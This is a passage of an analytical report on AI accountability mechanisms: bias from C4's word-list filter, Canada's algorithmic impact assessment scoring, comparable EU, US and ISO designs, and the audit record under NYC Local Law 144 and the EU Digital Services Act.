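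One filter deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. It removed about 30 million pages that had passed the other filters. These were 8% of the pages but held 21% of the tokens. Dodge and colleagues estimated which variety of English each page used and compared how much of each variety the filter removed. The last column below is calculated in the same way as an impact ratio, using the pages that the filter kept.

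| Variety of English | Pages removed | Share kept, relative to White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.72 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 1.00 |

These figures describe ways of writing, not the writers' race, which Dodge and colleagues did not try to establish. The model they used to classify the pages was trained on tweets and may be less accurate on ordinary web pages. Still, the differences are very large. After filtering, African American English made up only 0.07% of the collection.

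The filter also selected pages poorly. Only about 31% of a sample of the removed pages fell into groups that were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. The word list was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words.

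Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists. They expect models trained on the filtered text to work less well for the people whose writing is missing. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the filter.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did train models for comparison in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), though for a different purpose. They filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text largely failed to restore that knowledge. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering is only a partial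 safeguard.

### What a cleaning rule should require

Article 10 includes no test of whether cleaning has worked. The experiments suggest three things that a more specific rule should ask for.

The developer should state the purpose of each cleaning step specifically enough for someone to check whether the step worked. "Improve data quality" is too vague, but an auditor could check "correct hiring labels that disagree with the personnel files" by pulling a hundred files and counting the labels that still disagree. Having to state a purpose might also have made C4's creators ask why they were using a word list meant for search suggestions.

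The developer should keep the raw data and record what each step removed or changed, for which groups and why, because totals can hide the loss of a smaller group. Suppose the company deletes applicants with gaps in their employment, and this removes 12% of women and 4% of men. The share of women kept is then 0.92 times the share of men kept. That ratio could look harmless even if the company had deleted nearly everyone who took time off to care for a child, leaving the tool little data about such people to learn from.

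The developer should also train one version of the system on the raw data and another on the cleaned data, then test both on the same records. People should check these test records beforehand, and the records should include the kinds of applicant that the cleaning removed, since the city will still receive applications from people with career breaks. The comparison should cover overall accuracy and each group's selection rate and errors.

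Training twice would cost the company little for a tool the size of the city's, but it would be extremely expensive for the largest language models. Their developers could run the comparison on smaller models, as O'Brien and colleagues did, though a filter's effect on a small model may not carry over to a much larger one.

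## Impact assessments and the published record of them

A city may sign a contract for a ranking tool before the developer can compare two trained versions of it. In 2018 the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* proposed that public agencies look for possible harms before they buy. Under its five-part framework, an agency would assess its own system, give outside researchers a way to examine it, tell the public about it before acquiring it, invite comments, and let people challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use.

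The institute borrowed much of this from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, an American federal agency that plans a dam or a highway must describe the likely effects and compare the project with alternatives. Under the 2018 rules, the agency also had to publish a draft for the largest projects and respond to comments, and opponents could sue if it skipped a step. The act does not forbid harmful projects, and the Supreme Court held in 1989 that it prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. In 2025 the court told judges to defer to agencies on how much an assessment should cover. Such an assessment therefore depends on someone outside the agency reading it and having the power to object.

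### Canada's questionnaire

Canada made assessments compulsory for federal departments in 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and that make, or help officials make, decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply even when an official makes the final decision and the software only provides information.

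The directive does not bind cities, so suppose that a federal department is buying the ranking tool. A few years ago, the department might not have had to follow the directive. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies pointed out in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the directive excluded internal services, at a time when reports of AI in government hiring were adding to calls for wider rules. All three worked for the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the directive. The government expanded the directive's scope in April 2023.

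The department has to fill in an online questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, and it publishes the second version. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, updated in May 2026, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer earns points. An early version of the tool included questions about who had collected the training data and whether the system could override human decisions, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*.

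The last column below contains invented points for the ranking tool.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating; whether it serves disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | What it can do; who built it and who answers for it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs; whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 10 |
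| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and ecosystems; whether anyone can reverse them | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| **All risk areas** | | **65** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and what it did about their concerns | 4 | 10 | 4 |
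| Mitigation measures | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy | 37 | 67 | 57 |
| **All mitigation areas** | | **41** | **77** | **61** |

The score is normally the number of risk points. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the risk points. The score as a percentage of 169 then gives the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

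The ranking tool has 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. Its 61 mitigation points fall just short of the 61.6 (80% of the maximum) needed for a 15% deduction. With one more mitigation point, its risk score would fall to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48%, and the tool would drop to Level II. The department could then let the tool reject applicants by itself, whereas at Level III a person must make the final decision about every applicant.

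Any scoring system with fixed bands has borderline cases like this one, but some other consequences of the arithmetic are harder to defend. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that earned no consultation points could still reach 87% and take the full deduction. A system with the maximum points for its decision and its impact, and none for anything else, would score 60 points and be rated Level II. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but the example shows how much weight the formula puts on the kind of data a system uses, compared with what it does to people. A system whose department qualifies for the deduction would need about 150 of the 169 risk points to reach Level IV.

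The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. If the company that built the ranking tool refused to explain where some of its data came from, the tool might lose 12 risk points as a result. Its score would then fall to 83, or 49%, which would move it down to Level II. Environmental and safety assessors usually treat missing information as a reason for caution, whereas the Canadian rule lets it lower the risk score.

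Scores from different years are not comparable either, because the questionnaire has changed. An earlier version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

### What each level requires

The table follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of amendments that the government made in June 2025.

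| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A general account of how the system works, on a public website | Also an individual explanation to anyone refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
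| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | By a person | By a person |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | As Level I | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, only a Level IV system needs approval from outside the department that wants to use it, and the scoring makes Level IV hard to reach. At the two lowest levels, the official who runs the programme also approves the system, though the previous version of the directive required no approval at those levels.

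Peer review could make up for some of this. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks reviewers to first check the questionnaire against the department's documents. If they find errors, they should stop until the department has resolved them, since errors could lead to the wrong impact level and therefore the wrong duties. They then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy and security, which should take one to three months, according to the guide. They don't have to reproduce the system's results, so the review is closer to what Lam and colleagues call indirect verification than to a test.

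The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. The reviewers' report goes to the assistant deputy minister, who has to consider it but can launch the system anyway. The department then publishes the report, or a plain-language summary if it can justify withholding the rest on security, privacy or intellectual property grounds. Publishing a critical review could embarrass the department.

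Of the measures AI Now proposed, Canada adopted self-assessment, publication of the assessment, and a limited form of outside review. It did not adopt a public comment period. People can contest a decision a system made about them, but the directive gives them no separate way to challenge the assessment.

### What departments have published

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. In a review prepared for consultations in 2022, Bitar and colleagues counted five since April 2019. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* put the number at 18 in spring 2024. Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), an article for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, put it at 22 by that August, with nearly half covering systems at the immigration department.

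Bitar and colleagues blamed the low early count on the exemption for older systems and on the pandemic, and suggested that many departments may not have known about the directive. They also reported that the Treasury Board Secretariat had never disciplined anyone under it, although penalties can include fines for individuals.

Outsiders had little idea how many systems might be missing until November 2025, when the government published a register of AI in federal use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. About 39% of the systems were in production and 44% in development.

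Dividing 22 by 409 does not give a compliance rate, because departments have published more assessments since August 2024 and the register includes legal search engines, transcription software and other tools that make no decisions about people. Das and colleagues classify 86% of the systems as internal, but that term describes who operates a system, and the people it affects may be outside the government. Border officers use one listed system to score the risk of courier packages. Another picks out "essential details" for officials who assess employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers. A tool that helps an official decide can fall under the directive, so counting the systems it covers would require checking each one in the register.

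Nearly a quarter of the register's entries do not specify what data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to use the system or what they should do when they disagree with it. Das and colleagues found many entries that described error-prone tasks, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning that the software could be wrong. One system checks identity documents for people who apply for a social insurance number. Its entry emphasises that the technology can verify the documents, but contains little about poor photographs or new kinds of fraud.

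Das and colleagues interpret these gaps as a tacit shift of responsibility to staff. They may be right, but some of the gaps could also come from how this first version was compiled. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled it from existing sources, including the impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. The people who prepared most of those sources had not been asked about training or error rates. Das and colleagues also studied how departments describe their systems, which can't show how well the systems work.

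Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials responsible for the questionnaire, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but were still uneven in quality. IT departments wrote many of the early ones, and he thought that computer specialists might not be equipped to judge effects on human rights. Departments don't have to consult his team. He said that the results are usually better when they do, though he has an obvious interest in saying this. Entries on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* suggest that departments now publish more. The keywords for a 2021 assessment of ArriveCAN, a border app that recognised proof of vaccination, list only the assessment. Those for a 2025 assessment of facial recognition in passport applications also list a peer review and an analysis of effects on different groups.

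### A lawyer who reads them

William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye in 2024 that automated systems were profoundly changing the work of immigration and refugee lawyers. The immigration department's assessments are the main public source of information about those systems, which can affect whether his clients may work in Canada or must live apart from their spouses.

Tao had criticised the assessment process, and he and other lawyers had asked for the underlying analyses of effects on different groups, with little success. The department then published one of these analyses, for a tool that sorts work permit applications in an international youth programme. Tao called the publication "unheard of in terms of public disclosure." The analysis showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

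This is a single case, but it shows how an assessment can be useful even if it doesn't change what the department does. A lawyer who knows that travel history affects the sorting can address it in an application, or argue in court that an officer relied on it too heavily. Tao learned this from a supporting document that the department could have withheld at the time. He would have learned almost nothing from a published score of 48% alone.

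### Three other designs

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) lists ten components of an assessment process, including methods for measuring impacts and means of redress, and describes how each can fail. The comparison below covers only who has to act, what the public can read and who can stop a system.

| | Who must assess | What the public can read | Who can say no beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
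| Canada's directive | Federal departments | The completed questionnaire; a peer review or summary from Level II | An official inside the department, except at Level IV |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | For public authorities, a summary in an EU database, with exceptions | Only the organisation itself |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies using "high-impact" AI | An inventory of AI uses and summaries of waivers | An official inside the agency |
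| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody; it is voluntary | Whatever the organisation chooses | Whomever the organisation names |

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses a high-risk system. The organisation has to describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, whom the system could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. If the city were in the EU, it would have to assess the ranking tool once the postponed rules apply. A supermarket chain that used the same tool to hire cashiers would not have to, because Article 27 covers private employers only if they provide public services.

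The city would then send its results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act. The regulator doesn't have to approve them, but it can act later if it finds that the system is dangerous or breaks the law. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, asks for four things this process lacks: a way for people to challenge an assessment, a way to hold an organisation to the assessment's recommendations, intervention by authorities before harm occurs, and money for public participation. The money matters because the people with most to lose from a hiring or benefits system can seldom afford to spend weeks commenting on it.

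In the United States, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. The memo treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must record its purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. The signature is a good idea because investigators can identify who accepted the risk if the system later does harm.

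Agencies had until April 2026 to bring existing high-impact systems into line or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if it would seriously obstruct critical work, but the agency then has to publish a summary of the waiver. Agencies don't have to publish their impact assessments, so outsiders are left with the annual inventories, which list uses with short descriptions. The 2024 inventory, as first published, contained more than 1,700 uses, and agencies judged that 227 of them could affect rights or safety. A lawyer like Tao could learn from such a list that a system exists, but probably not which facts about a client it relies on.

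ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is guidance for any organisation that wants to assess an AI system. It covers when to carry out an assessment, whom to involve, how to record foreseeable benefits, harms and misuse, and how to get the result approved and keep it up to date. It covers what to consider more thoroughly than the Canadian questionnaire does, but it imposes no duties.

Companies carry out assessments that no law requires. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* describes 107 that Ashar, Ginena and colleagues conducted with staff who build recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at one large online company. That is almost five times as many as all of Canada's departments together had published by August 2024. The paper also reports that practice is not standardised across the industry, which would make it hard to compare different companies' assessments even if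 they published them.

### Whether organisations find their own harms

The usual criticism of all these designs is that an organisation asked to predict the harm it will do won't predict much. It has often spent money on the system already, and predicting more harm creates more work. The Canadian record is consistent with this, since departments published few assessments for years and the register is full of confident descriptions. But the document that Tao read came from the department that used the tool, and it was candid enough to be useful to a critic. The department had to answer specific questions about specific groups, which probably made it harder to write a bland analysis.

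Environmental assessment has a much longer record, and researchers have checked some of its forecasts. In 1991, Ralf Buckley published an audit of Australian environmental impact statements. He compared measurable predictions with what happened and scored each by the ratio of the smaller figure to the larger, so a perfect prediction would score 100%. The average was 44%. Predictions were less accurate when they understated the effects. Those averaged 33%, which corresponds to effects about three times as large as forecast, compared with 53% when the effects were as predicted or milder. Buckley could check only a small fraction of the statements, because few projects had collected suitable measurements afterwards.

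Paul Culhane's 1987 study of 239 forecasts in 29 American environmental impact statements found that fewer than 30% of the forecasts were clearly close to the actual result. Few were clearly wrong, and many were too vague to put in either group.

American agencies also seldom write a full statement. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported an official estimate that about 95% of environmental reviews were for routine actions exempt from detailed study, and that fewer than 1% led to a full statement. Most of the exemptions are surely reasonable, since work such as repainting an office doesn't need a long report. But each agency first judges whether its own project is routine, much as a Canadian department answers the questions that set its own impact level.

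The criticism is therefore only partly right. Organisations do list harms when a law makes them, and sometimes they overestimate the harms. More commonly, they write nothing, place a project in a category with lighter duties, or describe a harm too loosely for anyone to check. For example, an organisation that writes "The ranking tool may disadvantage some groups" has listed a harm, but no result could prove the statement wrong.

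Letting the affected people run the assessment would avoid the conflict of interest but raise other difficulties. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, discuss a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California, and ask who pays for such work and how an organisation responds to the evidence. The second question applies to every design in the table, because none of them requires an organisation to drop a system after an unfavourable assessment.

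### Effects on society, and checking the forecasts

Each of these designs covers one system or one use at a time. The Canadian questionnaire covers effects on communities and ecosystems as well as individuals, Article 27 covers groups of people, and ISO/IEC 42005 explicitly mentions societies. But some harms appear only when many organisations do the same thing. If one employer's tool marks down people with career breaks, they can apply elsewhere, but if two hundred employers buy the same tool, they may not find work at all. Each employer could still truthfully report that its own effect on the labour market was small.

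Environmental law had a partial answer to this. For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, federal rules required American agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other projects. An AI equivalent would need a list of who uses which systems, and the Canadian register is a start. Das and colleagues found that Microsoft had supplied 46 of the 409 systems, and that several departments had adopted or adapted the same chatbot. A fault in such a product could spread across the government, which would be hard to notice from individual assessments. Even a complete register would only show where effects might add up. Somebody would still have to measure them or, as some researchers suggest, simulate them before release.

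No AI counterpart to Buckley's audit seems to exist. Das and colleagues compared entries in the register with a theory of public administration, and Kaye interviewed two officials who oversee the assessment process and a lawyer who reads the results. Neither study compared a forecast with its outcome. A Canadian score would be hard to check against outcomes anyway, because it is a total of points for answers, and a score of 56% does not predict how many people a system will harm or how badly.

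Better material may become available under the 2024 draft of the Canadian amendments, which would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule a system, and publish information on how well the system works. To make use of those records, the department with the ranking tool would have to write forecasts that could prove wrong. It might predict that applicants with career breaks will reach the interview list at at least 0.9 times the rate of other applicants, and commit to publishing the actual figure after a year.

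## What audit laws have produced in practice

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring or promotion software to have it audited every year and to publish how often it favours each group of applicants. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Researchers have had time to study the results of both laws.

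### What New York requires

Local Law 144 applies to private employers, employment agencies and the city's own agencies. The employer has to do three things before it uses a covered tool:

1. Hire an independent auditor to carry out a "bias audit", and repeat this every year.
2. Post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
3. Tell applicants that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

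The auditor calculates impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race, up to 23 ratios in all. The law doesn't cover age or disability. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median.

The median is a poor cut-off for auditing the ranking tool. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a post, and 25 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If recruiters interview only the top ten, and those are eight men and two women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) recommends measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores, because employers set their own cut-offs.

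The law also has no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.25 and keeps using the tool has complied with Local Law 144, though it may have broken other laws against discrimination. The city reasoned that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and that employers would then demand fairer tools. This only works if applicants can find and understand the results.

### How employers decide that the law does not apply

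The law covers software that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in employment decisions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces it, defined that phrase in its rules. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool is covered only if the employer does one of the following:

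- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a human decision

All three depend on how the employer uses the tool, so the same software can be covered at one company and exempt at another. Recruiters who interview the top ten people on a ranked list are relying on the output alone. If their manager writes a policy that gives the score the same weight as work experience, the tool may fall outside the law, even if the recruiters still interview much the same people. The employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone.

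An employer also has a financial reason to avoid publishing an audit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants sue for more than that. The federal part of this risk has shrunk since the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to drop the four-fifths rule, but private lawsuits remain possible.

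### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a determined applicant could find what the law requires employers to publish. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and saved anything that might be an audit or a notice. The researchers then discarded anything that was neither.

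| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but this does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it chose not to post or posted somewhere hard to find. Employers may also have emailed notices to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply for any jobs.

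Some of these are violations and some are not, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but not those that should have and hadn't.

They also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York. The law did affect that company, though not in the way the city intended, and nobody knows whether its human recruiters are fairer than the tools.

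The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The search also took place within five months of the law taking effect. But the difficulty of finding the documents probably doesn't depend on the sample or the timing. Students often failed to find them even after clicking through 17 to 19 pages of a site, and they confused the audits with privacy notices, diversity statements and pay reports. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

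### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 until late 2024, and collected every audit they could find. They found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, so there were 116 audits in total. Their collection included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
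|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No date given for the tool's first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| No job or position identified | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out | 54% |

The first row differs from the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, mostly because the earlier study counted individual ratios and the later one counted audits with at least one low ratio. The later collection was also larger. If 9 in 386 ratios are low and an audit contains 23 of them, the chance that at least one is low is about 42%, assuming that low ratios are scattered at random. An employer could therefore truthfully say that nearly all of its ratios are above 0.8 even when its audit contains a warning sign about one group.

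The low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group fared badly compared with White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Missing information about applicants makes the ratios less reliable. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.90, and the auditor leaves out another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If those 200 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 180 ÷ 600, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If they were all women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for each published ratio for which they had the figures, and the lower end was below 0.8 in 70% of cases.

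That is a worst case, since the people who skip the question are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that they resembled the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. Auditors could easily narrow the range, because the tool also processed these applicants and the employer knows how many of them it selected. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out, but not how those people fared.

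Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The omissions are defensible because a ratio based on four people means very little, but the law therefore gives those applicants almost no information.

Three quarters of the reports used "historical data" from real applicants, which auditors may pool from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue appear to share some underlying results. This may be legal, but pooling can hide an employer with a harsh cut-off among others with lenient ones, and readers usually can't tell how much of the data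 came from the employer that posted the report.

Another 16% of the reports used "test data", which the law allows when there is too little real data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not have detected any discrimination by the tool against real applicants. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law also lets auditors decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and lets them exclude particular periods of historical data as long as they disclose it. An auditor who wanted to please a client could leave out the periods with unfavorable results.

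The yearly requirement should have let people see whether tools improve. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but only 13 of them had a successor in 2024. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could compare the two. Few reports included the tool's version number, so it is hard to know whether a ratio changed because of new software or new applicants.

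### How the city enforced the law

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of DCWP, told the city council in June 2025 that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said the agency had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of this record covering the law's first two years. DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). To find out why, the state auditors called 311, the city's information line, with test complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of those calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*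 reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants also cannot tell when an employer should have published an audit but did not.

DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for several of them.

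The choice of companies matters more than the gap between one and 17. DCWP took its 32 names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits, so it was checking employers that had made some effort to comply. We can learn nothing from either review about companies that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the more serious violation and probably the more common one.

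DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would train staff, track complaints properly and consult the city's technology office, which it had hardly used. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to investigate all of the problems the state auditors had listed. Those recommendations were the most likely to identify employers who had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the Comptroller's findings largely matches DLA Piper's.

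Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether DCWP could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own. The Comptroller concluded that it could act without a complaint but rarely did. DCWP's review of 32 companies suggests the Comptroller was right, at least about checking what employers have posted.

The agency got a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a research division for complex investigations. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's strategy for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's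 *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create an office for AI complaints inside DCWP.

Local Law 144 itself shows less sign of change. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement as quiet and warned employers not to count on that continuing.

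### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU avoided New York's biggest problem by deciding for itself which companies are covered. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. A company that disagrees has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did. Both lost in 2025.

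The audits are also far broader. An auditor must examine how the platform meets its duties under the act, which include handling reports of illegal content, explaining its recommendations and assessing the risks it creates for children and elections. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises and answer questions. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor may not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not charge a fee that depends on the result.

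For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Under the Commission's detailed rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Good results on other duties therefore cannot offset a serious failure, but the overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing platforms, since one that fails a single duty gets the same opinion as one that fails twenty. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to adopt a plan that follows the auditor's recommendations or explains why it will not. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, though it can remove confidential passages.

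The first reports came out in November 2024, and several of the largest platforms received negative overall opinions, even though the platforms had hired the auditors. Auditors in New York, by contrast, did not have to reach an opinion.

The reports are weaker on method. Daniel Holznagel, a lawyer who reviewed the first round in 2025 for the DSA Observatory, a project at the University of Amsterdam, criticised auditors for relying too much on benchmarks that the platforms had set. For example, the act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner but doesn't give a number of days. A platform that defines "timely" as two weeks would pass if it met that target, even though users might consider the wait too long, while a platform that chose three days might fail. Public and specific audit criteria, which Lam and colleagues call for, would have prevented this, but no one had written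 them.

Holznagel also objected that auditors had avoided conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating. An accounting firm's reluctance to contradict a regulator is understandable, but an independent check would have been most valuable on those matters because they are where the Commission most suspects a violation.

It is hard to know how closely auditors would agree, because each platform normally has only one auditor a year. A difference between two reports may come from the platforms, their benchmarks or the auditors' strictness. The Commission could test this by paying a second firm to repeat part of an audit.

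The audits don't yet seem to have driven enforcement. In December 2025, the Commission imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million, on X. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, and that the company had fallen short on its advertising archive and on researchers' access to data. But the Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audits appeared. Audits might still have effects that a list of fines wouldn't show, such as helping the Commission decide where to look next or leading a platform to fix a problem without announcing it.

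### What auditors report

Interviews with auditors help explain why the New York documents are so thin. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. The auditors they spoke to also had great difficulty getting data. An employer usually rents its tool from a vendor, which holds the model and often the data, but the law puts duties on the employer and none on the vendor.

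Some of the interviewees' claims go beyond the published record. According to Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, people in the industry thought that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In one documented case that may fit this pattern, an employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down, although the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

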